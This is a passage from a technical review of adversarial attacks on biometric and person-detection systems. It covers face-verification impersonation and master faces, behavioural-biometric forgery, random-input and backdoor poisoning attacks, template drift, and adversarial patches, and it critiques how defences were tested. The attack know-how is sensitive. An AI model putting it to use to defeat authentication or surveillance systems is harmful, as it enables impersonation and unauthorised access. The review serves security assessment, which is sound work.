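No bank or border agency would run the system at 0.227, because it lets in one stranger in twelve even without an attack. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, note that NIST's benchmark of face verification reports performance at one false match per million impostor comparisons, while most earlier attack studies used about one per thousand. Lowering the Turku system's false acceptance rate even to 1% would raise its false rejection rate to 17.9%. A strict system built on this network would therefore face a lower risk of impersonation than the 82.5% suggests, and a higher risk of an attack locking out the right person than the 49.5% suggests.

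A strict threshold also limits how much an ordinary impostor gains by trying again. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) puts the chance of success in Q attempts at no more than about Q times the false match rate. With a false match rate of one in a million, 30 attempts give a chance of at most 3 in 100,000. With a rate of 8.3%, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 35% of the time.

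A stricter threshold helps less against a computed attack. Kim and colleagues still impersonated people at the one-in-a-million setting on several openly published networks, using only the similarity scores the systems returned. An access system should therefore hide its scores and limit attempts, and an assessor should repeat the attack at the threshold the operator will use.

An attacker who does not need to match one particular person can use a "master face", an image made to match many people at once. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (Nazari, Branco and Jourdan, 2023) reports a white-box test on the network FaceNet in which nine such images together matched between 57% and 58.5% of the people in a test collection. However, *Casting the Net!* reports that earlier master faces did no better than ordinary impostors under its own threat model, which allows the attacker 5,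 10 or 30 attempts.

### What happens before the network

Mahmoudifar altered crops that the detector had already aligned. In a complete system, the attacker changes a photograph before the software detects the face, and detection can shift the attacker's pattern relative to the network's input.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how the choice of face detector affects the success of attacks. They ran three evasion attacks on 3,000 celebrity photographs, changing only the detector in front of the recognition network. Almost every attack succeeded when the system used the detector the attack was designed for. With a different detector, the success rate fell as low as 22%.

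Even with the right detector, the attacks lost some strength because the alteration slightly moved the detected box. For one attack, the average similarity between the altered image and the original rose from −0.58 to −0.30 when the software had to find the face again. These attacks had budgets of 8 to 12 grey levels, at least six times Mahmoudifar's largest, so the Turku attack would probably lose much of its strength in a complete system.

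But an attacker can prepare for this. When Croft and colleagues computed their attacks over several detectors and resizing methods at once, one attack's success rate against a mismatched detector rose from 66% to 90%, although they had probably included that detector in the computation.

Starting from the crop also assumes a rather odd attacker, because anyone who can write data directly into a phone's face check could replay a photograph of the owner instead. Faint changes matter more when a person may also look at the picture. Nazari and colleagues give the example of a wanted criminal who applies for a licence online with a photograph that a human would recognise as him but the software would identify as somebody else.

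### Preprocessing defences

Mahmoudifar also tried four ways of removing the attack before the crop reaches the network, all of which need little computation. JPEG recompression at quality 50 discards fine detail. Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels, and a median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it. Reducing the colour depth to 4 bits leaves 16 possible values per colour channel. The table shows the share of correct decisions on the 400 pairs, with the attacks at ε = 0.010.

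| Defence | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| JPEG recompression | 99.5% | 66.5% | 59.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 99.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| Median filter | 99.8% | 59.3% | 50.8% |
| 4-bit colour | 99.0% | 58.3% | 51.8% |

The 100% accuracy in the first row follows from how Mahmoudifar chose the pairs. The defences barely reduced accuracy on clean images, and JPEG recompression nearly doubled it under the stronger attack. But half the pairs are genuine, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Under projected gradient descent, accuracy with the median filter or 4-bit colour was also about 50%.

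Rounding to 4-bit colour is a weak defence because it leaves the average change at 1.3 grey levels. The 16 values lie 17 levels apart, so rounding removes a change of 1.3 levels at most pixels, but about one pixel in 13 is close enough to a boundary to jump by the full 17. The simplified matcher only adds up weighted pixels, so it would be hardly any safer. The real network did somewhat better, perhaps because the large, scattered jumps disturb the pattern.

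Mahmoudifar computed every attack against the undefended network and applied the defence afterwards, so none of these attacks was adaptive. An attacker who expected Gaussian blur could easily include it in the gradient calculation, since blur is a weighted sum of pixels. The 59.3% for JPEG recompression is therefore best read as an upper bound on how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it.

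### The 2025 competition

Blur was also part of the winning entry in a larger test. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at that year's International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). In one track, teams built face recognition systems meant to keep working under attack, and in the other they built detectors to flag altered images. The organisers supplied training images with ten kinds of attack and withheld a test set of 11,000 genuine pairs, 100,000 impostor pairs, 44,000 evasion attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks.

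All the attacks were black-box. The organisers computed the gradient-based ones on a separate network and relied on transfer to the teams' systems. These are the published results for recognition under attack, with only the better of Gradient Ascent's two similar entries:

| Team and method | Equal error rate, clean | Equal error rate, attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma: Gaussian blur | 4.1% | 25.9% | 30.8% |
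| Gradient Ascent: image-restoration network | 12.9% | 34.4% | 35.4% |
| SaeidUCC: adversarial training | 39.2% | 49.6% | 52.5% |

Team-Roma's success may be due as much to its recognition network as to the blur, because its system was already by far the most accurate on clean images. The last row does not settle whether adversarial training (training a network on attacked images) works, because SaeidUCC's system could barely tell people apart even on clean images.

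The averages also combine very different attacks. Against Team-Roma's system, evasion attempts succeeded 14.0% and 40.6% of the time with two variants of the fast gradient sign method, 71.1% when the organisers drew a grid of black lines over the face, and 81.8% when they altered the most significant bits of the pixel values. The last two attacks use no gradient and leave obvious marks, so a person, or perhaps a simple quality check, would catch them. They are reasonable tests of how the system handles damaged images, but they don't represent a discreet attacker well.

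Tremoço and colleagues conclude that evasion is generally easier than impersonation, the reverse of Mahmoudifar's result. Two attacks appeared in both forms, which allows a fair comparison. Against Team-Roma, they succeeded 14.0% and 40.6% of the time as evasion but 6.1% and 19.8% as impersonation. SaeidUCC's system showed the opposite pattern, but its accuracy on unaltered images was so poor that this is weak evidence. The two studies probably disagree because Mahmoudifar's lax threshold favours impersonation and because, on an unknown network, matching a particular person's embedding is harder than moving away from one's own. An assessor should measure both evasion and impersonation rather than assume that either is easier.

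The best detector in the other track missed only 0.19% of attacks, but it flagged 3.47% of clean images. That false alarm rate might be tolerable for a single passport photograph, but on a phone that checks once a second, it would mean a false alarm about every 29 seconds. It is also unclear how well the detector would do against an attacker trying to fool both it and the face matcher.

Relying on transfer makes the competition easier for the defenders, though not always by much. *StyleAT* (2026) tested seven undefended face networks, all more than 99% accurate on clean images, with "semantic" attacks, which alter the appearance of the face instead of adding faint noise. On average, one attack kept 76% to 86% of its white-box success when transferred to another network, so keeping the network secret would protect only modestly against it. A second attack kept 43% to 68%.

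### What the wider literature adds

In their survey, Kilany and Mahfouz sort defences into those that change how the network learns and those that process the image before it reaches the network, to remove or detect the perturbation.

According to Kilany and Mahfouz, adversarial training protects against the attacks used in training but leaves the system vulnerable to others, takes longer, and often lowers accuracy on clean images because it distorts the embeddings. Many attack detectors have proved easy to bypass, and those for faces have mostly worked only with a small, fixed group of people. To limit the harm to honest users, purification cleans only the images a detector has flagged, so it can work no better than the detector does.

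In their table of defences, the examples of adversarial training and image transformation all come from general image collections, such as ImageNet and handwritten digits, not faces. Those results may not carry over to face verification, because a network that compares two people it has never seen is a different target from one that sorts images into fixed classes. The Turku and IJCB tests are therefore more useful than their size or design would suggest, even though neither tested its defences against an adaptive attack.

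### When the check repeats through a session

An attack on continuous authentication has to keep working while the attacker moves, blinks and looks away, whereas an attack on a single comparison only has to work once. The difficulty depends on how the software combines the scores from successive comparisons.

Palmetshofer, Findling and Kurz (2026), in *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms*, tested a system that looks through the front camera once a second and keeps a running trust score. Each new similarity score Z pulls the trust X towards it:

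X(new) = 0.978·X(old) + 0.022·Z.

The device locks when X falls below 0.5. If the camera sees no face, the trust decays towards zero instead.

In recordings of 25 volunteers under controlled conditions, the system locked out every intruder, after 8 to 22 seconds on average. It wrongly locked out owners more often during everyday phone use, in 27 of 121 five-minute recordings, or roughly once every 20 minutes. This happened most often when part of the face was hidden or outside the picture. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 cut these lockouts to 10 recordings but raised the average time to lock out an intruder from 9 to 20 seconds.

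None of these intruders tried to fool the system, but the formula allows a rough estimate of what would happen if they did. With a steady score Z, a starting trust X₀ and a threshold τ, the time until the phone locks is

t = 45 · ln[(X₀ − Z) / (τ − Z)] seconds.

If the trust starts at 0.65, the average in everyday use, and the threshold is 0.5, an intruder who scores 0.1 keeps access for about 14 seconds. An attack that raises the score to 0.4 extends this to 41 seconds, and one that holds it at 0.5 or above keeps the phone unlocked indefinitely. A partial attack can therefore prolong access even though it would fail a single check at the same threshold.

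When a system averages scores across frames, one successful frame achieves very little. If a successful frame scores 0.7 and a failed one 0.1, the attack has to succeed in about two thirds of frames to keep the average at 0.5. Under the best-frame rule in Corsight's police software, however, a single successful frame is enough to impersonate someone. An assessor should therefore run the attack through the whole session logic, with real video, and report the time to lockout.

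### Physical attacks

The attacks described so far change image data. Evidence that attackers can also fool face recognition with something they wear goes back about ten years. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, traces the approach to patterned eyeglass frames by Sharif and colleagues, which could make the wearer unrecognisable or recognisable as someone else. Later researchers tried stickers, masks, make-up and projected light. The survey also reports physical tests in which three-dimensional face coverings got past two phone systems, two access-control systems and four commercial services for detecting fake faces, so a spoof detector alone is not sufficient protection.

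Success rates are harder to interpret. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), ten people wore a patch designed using the face network ArcFace. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% of video frames indoors and 66% outdoors. FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% indoors and 96% outdoors. An attack normally works best on the network it was made for, so FaceNet's higher rates probably reflect its weakness or its threshold more than unusually good transfer. Filming the same people without the patch would show how many of these errors happen anyway.

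A wearer who evades recognition in 63% of single frames has a lower chance of walking past a police camera unrecognised if the software keeps the best score from several frames. With ten independent frames, the wearer would escape about 1% of the time, or 66% of the time if the per-frame rate were 96%. Real frames resemble one another, so the true chance lies between these ten-frame figures and the single-frame rates. Measuring it requires testing whole passes in front of the camera.

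Some physical attacks need no gradients. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which current systems were highly vulnerable to a face printed on a T-shirt. Robustness to small pixel changes would not help against this attack, because the input looks like an ordinary face of the wrong person. Software that picks the largest face in view, such as Palmetshofer and colleagues', could be vulnerable to the same attack if the printed face is larger than the real one.

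Physical attacks are still harder to carry out than digital ones. According to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), recent methods often require fabrication, special equipment or separate work for each person, and adversarial make-up has been difficult to reproduce in the real world. These difficulties reduce the number of likely attackers but offer little protection against a determined one, who can practise on the same software at home.

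The most useful physical tests record where an attack fails. *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain* (2019) tests attacks on a full chain of face detection, recognition and spoof detection, and counts how many fail at each stage. It also allows several attempts before the system blocks the user, as most practical systems do. If the spoof detector stops nearly all the failed attacks, the face matcher adds little protection, and an attacker who evades the spoof detector will get in.

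## Testing authentication from movement and touch

Gradient attacks work on photographs, and also on the short sensor signals a phone uses to recognise its owner by movement. Benegui and Ionescu (2020) say in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Systems for User Identification* that they were the first to try a range of these attacks on networks that identify people from a phone's motion sensors. They measured something rather different from breaking into a phone, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

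### Confusing 50 known users

Benegui and Ionescu trained four convolutional networks, with 4 to 12 layers, to tell 50 people apart by how the phone moved when they tapped it. They converted each 1.5-second motion signal into an image. The networks misidentified the person in 4–8% of unaltered signals. When an attack altered the signals to target a particular network, that network's error rate rose to at least 99.5%.

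The attacks differed far more in how well they transferred to other networks. The saliency-map attack changes the input values that most strongly affect the answer, while DeepFool makes the smallest change it can find that alters the answer. Saliency-map examples made for the 12-layer network caused 84–93% error on the other three networks. DeepFool examples caused 5–9%, hardly more than with no attack. DeepFool's examples only just cross the first network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is probably in a slightly different place.

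An assessor who had tried only DeepFool would have concluded that attacks on motion data do not transfer. However, the comparison between DeepFool and the saliency-map attack is not quite fair, because Benegui and Ionescu used the default settings of a public attack library, which did not give the two attacks the same perturbation budget. The saliency-map attack may have changed the signals more.

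The 99.5% error rate is much closer to a lockout rate than to a break-in rate, because the experiment counts any of the 49 wrong names as an error. When the altered signal comes from the phone's owner, any wrong name locks the owner out. An altered signal from one of the other 49 people unlocks the phone only if the network names the owner, which would happen about 2% of the time if the wrong names are evenly spread. A real thief would probably not be one of the 50 people in the experiment.

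The experiment also assumes that the attacker can write to the sensor data, in which case a simple replay might be enough.

### From a computed signal to a moving hand

An attacker without access to the data stream has to perform the computed movement by hand, and nobody can do that exactly. *Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI* (2024) allows for this by adding random noise to the computed signal before testing it. This is easy to do, but a hand's errors are probably smoother than random noise and more alike from one attempt to the next. Recording people as they try to perform the movement would be a better test.

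*On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) cites an experiment in which Serwadda and Phoha programmed a robotic finger with statistics of how people in general touch their phones. The finger raised the equal error rate of touch authentication by touching the screen, without access to the phone's software.

Recent designs assume attackers who prepare. *BioMoTouch* (2026) considers someone who secretly films the victim and repeatedly adjusts their own touches to match, and *FingerSlid* (2025) considers someone who hides an accelerometer beside the phone to record its vibrations. There is less research on computed attacks. *Evaluating Deep Learning Models and Adversarial Attacks on Accelerometer-Based Gesture Authentication* (2021) found only a handful of relevant studies in all of behavioural biometrics.

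### Random inputs

An attacker who can submit data directly may not need to know anything about the owner. Suppose a system uses a single feature, scaled from 0 to 1, and the owner's samples all lie below 0.5 while everyone else's lie above it. A classifier that accepts everything below 0.5 makes no mistakes on real people, but it also accepts half of all numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

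Zhao and colleagues use this example to explain why a false acceptance rate can understate the danger of guessing. They define the acceptance region of a classifier f with n features as

A = {x in [0, 1]ⁿ : f(x) = accept}.

The whole space has a volume of 1, so the volume of A is exactly the chance that a uniformly random input gets in.

The owner's own samples fill very little of this space. If they cover at most half the range of each of the n features, they fit in a box with at most 2⁻ⁿ of the space's volume. In touch data with 27 features, owners' samples covered more than half of each range, but still only about 0.013% of the space on average. A classifier could reject nearly everything else, but training penalises it only for mistakes on real samples, so it can accept large regions that contain no real samples.

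Zhao and colleagues measured the effect with a million random inputs per model. They used gait data from 30 people and touch data from 35:

| Model | Gait: strangers accepted | Gait: random inputs accepted | Touch: strangers accepted | Touch: random inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 16.0% | 24% | 32.5% | 49% |
| Radial support vector machine | 14.0% | 18% | 26.5% | 41% |
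| Random forest | 9.0% | 3% | 21.0% | 23% |
| Convolutional network | 21.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 30% |

The study's most striking result comes from face recognition with a random forest, which accepted 78% of random inputs but only 3% of strangers. For the convolutional networks in the table, the two rates are about equal on average, but some users are still very exposed. Some gait models accepted nearly every random input and only about 20% of strangers, and the convolutional network also accepted random inputs clearly more often than strangers for some users.

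When Zhao and colleagues moved the acceptance threshold towards its extremes, the convolutional network still accepted about as many random inputs on touch data. An operator who raised the threshold would therefore lock out more owners and stop few random inputs.

At a 30% acceptance rate, an attacker needs just over three attempts on average to find an accepted input, and can then submit it repeatedly. The earlier session calculation assumed that attempts are independent, which no longer holds, and the phone never locks unless it also checks for repeated inputs.

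Systems that compare an embedding with a stored template are probably less vulnerable to random inputs than classifiers are. On artificial data, a matcher based on cosine similarity accepted almost no random inputs, although its equal error rate was higher than the classifiers'. Zhao and colleagues expect one-class models such as CNNAuth's, which draw a boundary around the owner, to resist random inputs too if they behave like distance-based matchers. They also cite a study by Garcia and others in which random inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution worked on only one of 16 victims. Another attack in that study, which trained a substitute network and refined it through queries, succeeded up to 93% of the time.

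### Forging mouse movements

An attacker has often observed the owner using the device. In *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics*, Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues (2019) assumed that malware on the victim's computer records mouse movements while authentication runs on a remote server, and that the attacker can see neither the neural network nor its decisions.

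The target was a convolutional network whose filters slide along the time axis. Tan and colleagues tested it on two public datasets, Balabit with 10 users and TWOS with 23, and measured how many forged movements it accepted:

| Source of the movement | Balabit | TWOS |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary stranger, at the equal error rate | 12.5% | 29.2% |
| Random movement with the victim's statistics | 31.8% | 26.4% |
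| A network trained to imitate the victim | 55–69% | 39–41% |
| A gradient attack on a substitute network of a different design | 34–41% | 36–43% |
| A gradient attack on a substitute network of the same design | 81.7% | 58.7% |

The first row matters because a forgery is useful only if it fools the system more often than a stranger's own movements do. If the system ran at its equal error rate, the statistical forgery would do no better than a stranger on TWOS, and the imitating network would do only 10 to 12 percentage points better.

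Imitation is also limited because, as Tan and colleagues note, even a perfect copy of the victim's behaviour is accepted only as often as the victim is. At the equal error rate, that would be about 87% of the time on Balabit and 71% on TWOS. A gradient attack doesn't have this limit, because it searches for any input the network scores highly, whether or not it resembles the victim's behaviour.

The gradient attack worked much better when the attacker guessed the network's design, so keeping the design secret gave some protection. Forgeries made using substitute networks of a different design fooled those substitutes 85–100% of the time, but the real target less than half the time. When the substitute shared the target's design, success against the target roughly doubled on Balabit.

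The phone in the earlier example decides every three seconds and locks after two rejections in a row. If its decisions are independent, an attacker accepted 81.7% of the time would last about 106 seconds on average. The owner, rejected 12.5% of the time, would last only about twice as long.

Crude methods are also worth testing. In Tan and colleagues' results, the statistical forgery succeeded 61.5% of the time against a support vector machine on Balabit, compared with 38–54% for the imitating network. This is an exception to their conclusion that neural networks consistently beat the statistical forgery.

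### Reusing recorded input

Attackers may find it even simpler to reuse the victim's own behavior. *SCRAP* (2020) tested this on mouse authentication by composing new input from recorded movements, and *Adversarial attacks against mouse- and keyboard-based biometric authentication* (López, Solano and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to typing. The attacks succeeded up to 87% of the time with the mouse and 86% with the keyboard. They also transferred better between types of model than generic adversarial attacks did, and were harder to defend against.

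Both findings make sense, because a gradient attack exploits the peculiarities of one network, whereas recorded input contains the owner's real habits.

One defence is to look for input that the system has seen before, or that does not suit the task. *How effective is mouse dynamics against web bots* tested a combination of such checks on two websites. One of its models detected every synthetic movement and most recordings replayed from the other site, because the two sites' tasks differed in complexity. A recording from the same site would not show that difference. The study concluded that no single technique was enough, and its task was to distinguish people from software, which is easier than distinguishing one person from another.

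### Adding a face to a gesture

Combining two traits seems an obvious defence, since an attacker must forge both. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues tested a phone that checks how its user picks it up and then photographs their face, in *Evaluating a Bimodal User Verification Robustness Against Synthetic Data Attacks* (2025). They made 86 composite users by pairing gestures from one public dataset with faces from another.

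Gupta and colleagues used a convolutional network to turn each face into 512 numbers and standard software to summarise each gesture in 400. A one-class model then checked whether these numbers resembled the owner's samples. They combined face and gesture either by joining the numbers into one list for a single model or by averaging the scores of two separate models.

For the strongest attack, they generated faces and gestures with generative adversarial networks. In such a system, one network learns to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The table gives the share of attempts accepted:

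| System | Owner | Stranger | Both traits synthetic | Only face synthetic | Only gesture synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture alone | 89.10% | 4.73% | – | – | 2.44% |
| Face alone | 98.23% | 0.44% | – | 75.34% | – |
| Joined features | 97.73% | 0.33% | 78.72% | 27.09% | 0.81% |
| Averaged scores | 98.09% | 1.89% | 56.63% | 89.53% | 14.07% |

Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that combining the traits improves robustness is only partly true. When the scores were averaged, the system accepted 89.53% of attempts with a synthetic face, compared with 75.34% for the face check alone. The gesture in those attempts apparently came from the real owner, so its good score helped the combined score pass the threshold. The results do not cover the more likely attack, in which a thief shows a synthetic face but picks up the phone with their own hand.

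Synthetic gestures got in 2.44% of the time, while real strangers got in 4.73% of the time. The synthetic gestures were therefore worse at passing as the user than other people's ordinary movements. The low 2.44% rate is evidence that the attack was weak, not that the gesture is robust, and a better generator might succeed much more often.

How the phone combines the scores matters more than how many traits it checks. If it required each trait to pass separately and the two results were independent, a fully synthetic attempt would succeed 0.0244 × 0.7534, or about 1.8%, of the time, but the owner would pass only about 87.5% of the time, down from 98%. Averaging the scores avoids rejecting the owner as often because a strong score can make up for a weak one, but an attacker can exploit the same property.

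Gupta and colleagues also tested random inputs, drawing numbers from within the range of each owner's data. The one-class face model accepted 20.93% of these inputs and the gesture model accepted none, so a one-class model is not necessarily safe from random inputs.

### Backdoors planted during training

These attacks all leave the model unchanged. In *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems*, Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues (2026) instead tampered with the training data so that the model would accept a stranger whose signal contained a short fixed pattern, called the trigger. Their attacker knows how the system prepares its data and the general type of network it uses, and can alter a small fraction of the training samples, but never sees the network's weights.

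The data came from 51 people who typed, read text, browsed a picture gallery and tapped on a phone. Lahrech and colleagues trained two kinds of encoder, a one-dimensional convolutional network and an LSTM, which reads a signal step by step and carries a memory forward. Both learned from triplets: an anchor sample a, a second sample p from the same person and a sample n from someone else. Training reduces

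max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 1),

where d is the distance between embeddings. This moves a person's own samples together until strangers are at least 1 farther away.

The attack adds the trigger to some strangers' samples and labels them as the target's. Training then pulls the trigger towards the target, whoever produced the rest of the signal. These are the results for the convolutional encoder:

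| Task | Strangers accepted, clean model | Strangers accepted, backdoored model | Signals with trigger accepted | Difference made by trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 18% | 27% | 35% | +8 points |
| Reading | 20% | 26% | 36% | +10 points |
| Gallery | 29% | 36% | 30% | −6 points |
| Tapping | 33% | 40% | 48% | +8 points |

The attack succeeded 30% to 48% of the time, but the same backdoored models also accepted 26% to 40% of strangers who did not use the trigger. Using the trigger raised acceptance by at most 10 percentage points, and on the gallery task it lowered acceptance. For the LSTM, the gains were at most 8 points. With only 51 people, some of these differences may be due to chance.

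The poisoning reduced the model's overall accuracy more than a good backdoor should. For typing, the false acceptance rate rose from 18% to 27%, and the acceptance rate for genuine attempts fell from 81% to 72%. An operator who compared the model with an earlier version would probably notice the difference.

Lahrech and colleagues consider their attack stealthier than projected gradient descent, which succeeded 48–68% of the time on the same convolutional networks when the attacker had full access to them. They argue that performance monitoring would show gradient attacks as a large rise in false acceptances. But an attack at decision time changes only the attacker's own signal and leaves the model's decisions about other users unchanged, so monitoring would reveal little unless such attacks were common.

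The study shows that poisoned data can weaken these models, but it is poor evidence that a hidden trigger can reliably get strangers accepted. It reports no defence. A trigger's success rate means little by itself, so it is more useful for an assessor to compare how often the same model accepts strangers with and without the trigger.

### Models that keep learning from their user

A system that adapts to its user learns from the samples it accepts as new examples of the owner, so if it wrongly accepts an intruder's samples, it learns from those too.

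A simple model shows how small steps can add up. Suppose the system stores one template t and, after accepting a sample x, replaces the template with

t + η(x − t),

where η is the learning rate. The system accepts samples within a distance r of the template. An intruder who can produce samples at the edge of that range, in the direction of their own behaviour, moves the template by ηr each time. If their natural behaviour starts at a distance D, the system will accept it after about (D − r)/(ηr) updates. With r = 1, D = 3 and η = 0.05, that is 40 updates, or two minutes if the system learns from a window every three seconds. No single sample looks unusual.

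The intruder still needs a way to get the first samples accepted, such as mimicry or access to the data stream. Zhao and colleagues call this gradual approach the "frog-boiling" attack. Lahrech and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic on poisoning through template updates.

An attacker could also use poisoned updates to make the owner's behaviour look more erratic, without steering the model towards their own. In an experiment on artificial data, Zhao and colleagues made one user's samples more varied and left those of the other 49 users unchanged. That user's measured error rates rose only slightly, but the share of random inputs accepted approached 100%. Such poisoning could therefore open the system to almost anyone who can submit data, while its usual error rates stay nearly the same.

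Designers could set a fixed limit on how far the template can move from the one recorded at enrolment. With a limit of L, an intruder whose natural behaviour lies more than L + r from the original template can never get in by shifting it. The penalty in Dibya and colleagues' typing system discourages this movement but sets no fixed limit. Designers could also allow updates only after a password or another strong check, which would stop an intruder who finds the phone unlocked from changing the template. In either case, an assessor should repeat the impostor and random-input tests after a long series of hostile updates, since testing the newly enrolled model doesn't show how the updated one will perform.

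### Defences and the attacks they faced

Some papers claim robustness without reporting attack results. InfoLab's *Behavioral Biometrics for Continuous and Adversarially Robust User Authentication on Smartphones* reports equal error rates as low as 0.09%, but its figures measure ordinary accuracy.

Training with noise has produced the most impressive numbers. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense in Behavioral Authentication Systems Through Random Projections*, Islam and Anam (2024) used voice data from 86 people and drawing data from 193. They multiplied each sample by a secret random matrix that shortened it, then approximately reversed the multiplication. They added the resulting slightly distorted copies to the training data.

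| Data | Attack | Success on original network | Success on defended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Fast gradient sign | 99.08% | 1.28% |
| Voice | Saliency map | 99.12% | 1.77% |
| Drawing | Fast gradient sign | 83.37% | 1.07% |
| Drawing | Saliency map | 83.46% | 9.27% |

Islam and Anam made all the adversarial examples for the original network and then tried them on the defended one. The results therefore measure transfer, meaning whether examples made for one network also fool another. Transfer can fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness, as it did with the DeepFool examples. Islam and Anam argue that an attacker without the secret matrices cannot train a similar network. But the attacker knows how the system generates the matrices, and could draw others of the same kind and train a substitute on those. They did not test this attack, and they leave stronger attackers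 to future work.

The accuracy figures also need checking. Validation accuracy on drawing data rose from 81.21% to 99.88% after Islam and Anam added noise. They drew both training and validation samples from the noisy data, so distorted copies of the same record probably ended up in both sets.

Zhao and colleagues instead used noise as synthetic impostors. They generated random vectors whose values tended to lie away from the owner's average and trained the classifier to reject them. The convolutional networks then accepted practically no random feature vectors, down from 20% for gait and 30% for touch. Their acceptance of strangers fell from 21.5% to 17.0% for gait but rose from 32.5% to 37.5% for touch.

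This protection was narrow. When Zhao and colleagues submitted random raw touch signals, which the system first had to convert into features, the network still accepted 26% of them, down from 32% before the defence. The rate fell to zero only when they added such signals to the training data. Synthetic impostors seem to protect mainly against the kind of randomness they resemble. An attacker could use another kind or follow a gradient, and the study tested neither attack.

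A confidence threshold takes less work to add because it requires no retraining. In *Data-driven behavioural biometrics for continuous and adaptive user verification*, Verma, Moghaddam and Anwar (2021) attacked random forests that identified 51 people from phone and watch movements, reducing accuracy from 97.6% to 28%. The wrong answers had low confidence scores, so the researchers made the system ignore any answer below a threshold and ask for a code instead. Only 2 of 457 samples from the phone's accelerometer then produced a wrong answer above the threshold.

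Verma and colleagues call the system "immune to adversarial attacks", but their attack was designed only to change the model's answer, not to raise its confidence score above the threshold. An adaptive attacker would continue until the score was high enough. In the system's second step, which separates the owner from impostors, wrong answers already had average confidence scores of 0.50 to 0.75, so such an attacker might not need to raise the score much.

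Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, performed poorly even without an adaptive attack. Benegui and Ionescu's ensemble had an error rate of 2.45% on unaltered signals, lower than any single network's, but its error rose to as much as 86.75% under attack. An ensemble helps only if its members fail on different inputs, but saliency-map examples made for one network also fooled most of the others. The attack on Gupta and colleagues' combination of face and gesture was not adaptive either, because their generators imitated each trait separately and did not use the rule that combined them.

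Two of the studies come closer to the right test. *Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI* includes an attacker who has access to the authenticator and picks whichever attack model makes it perform worst. *FingerSlid* sends a different vibration through the phone at each check to prevent replay, since an old recording would contain the wrong one. It then considers an attacker who has the owner's data and device permissions, filters the old vibration out of a recording and tries to predict the next one. That attack targets the defence directly, but the attacker may not need to predict the vibration. An attacker who can read the current vibration and write to the sensor data quickly enough could insert it into the recording, so the test should also cover that case.

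## Testing person detection

If the person detector misses an attacker, the attacker does not need to fool tracking or re-identification. Attackers usually hide from a detector with an adversarial patch, such as a printed picture held in front of the body. The patch changes only one region of the image, but the change can be as strong as the attacker likes.

### How a detector scores a person

YOLO is a family of fast detectors that process the whole image in one pass. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) attacked YOLOv5 in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*. YOLOv5 divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes for each cell. Each box has an objectness score, which rates how likely it is to contain any object, and a probability for each class, such as "person". The final score for a class is the objectness score multiplied by that class's probability,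 so an objectness of 0.9 and a person probability of 0.9 give 0.81.

The software usually finds several boxes around the same person. It keeps the one with the highest score, deletes others that overlap it heavily, and discards anything below the detection threshold. If three boxes around one person score 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66 and the threshold is 0.5, lowering only the best box to 0.40 doesn't hide the person, because the second box takes its place. The attack has to push every box around the person below the threshold. Since a box's score is its objectness multiplied by its person probability, neither has to fall far. An objectness of 0.6 and a person probability of 0.8 give 0.48, and if no other box scores higher, the system misses the person.

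The later stages then have nothing to process in that frame. Police live facial recognition is an exception because it detects faces directly, and a shirt that hides the body from a person detector would leave the face visible.

### The worst patch across all conditions

Let S be the highest score of any box around a person. The quantity to test is

R = min E[ S(A(x, δ, t)) ],

where x is an image of a person, A is the step that places the patch δ on them, and t describes the viewing angle, distance and lighting. E averages over images and conditions, and the minimum is over every patch the budget allows. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé started this line of work in 2019 with the first printable patches against person detectors, according to Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*.

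The minimum over patches is taken after averaging over images because someone wearing a printed patch has to choose it before setting out. Picking the most damaging patch for each image separately is sensible when the attacker edits image files, but it will overstate what one printed patch can do.

The average can also hide failures. If a person scores 0.9 in six views from the side and 0.1 in four views from the front, the mean is 0.58, which is above the threshold of 0.5, yet the system misses the person in four of the ten views. A better measure is the number of views in which S falls below the threshold, reported separately for each distance, angle and light level.

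Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches with a phone and found that distance, angle and light all affected detection. Accuracy rose from 60% close to the camera to 85% at nine metres. With defences running, accuracy was 30% to 50% lower when the camera faced the patch within about 30 degrees of straight on than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks. A detector could therefore pass a test in bright light with one camera nine metres away and still fail at a doorway, where people are close to the camera. The trends are more reliable than the exact figures, because the 540 frames include only 18 per patch to cover three distances, five light levels and a half-circle of angles.

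### Average precision and missed people

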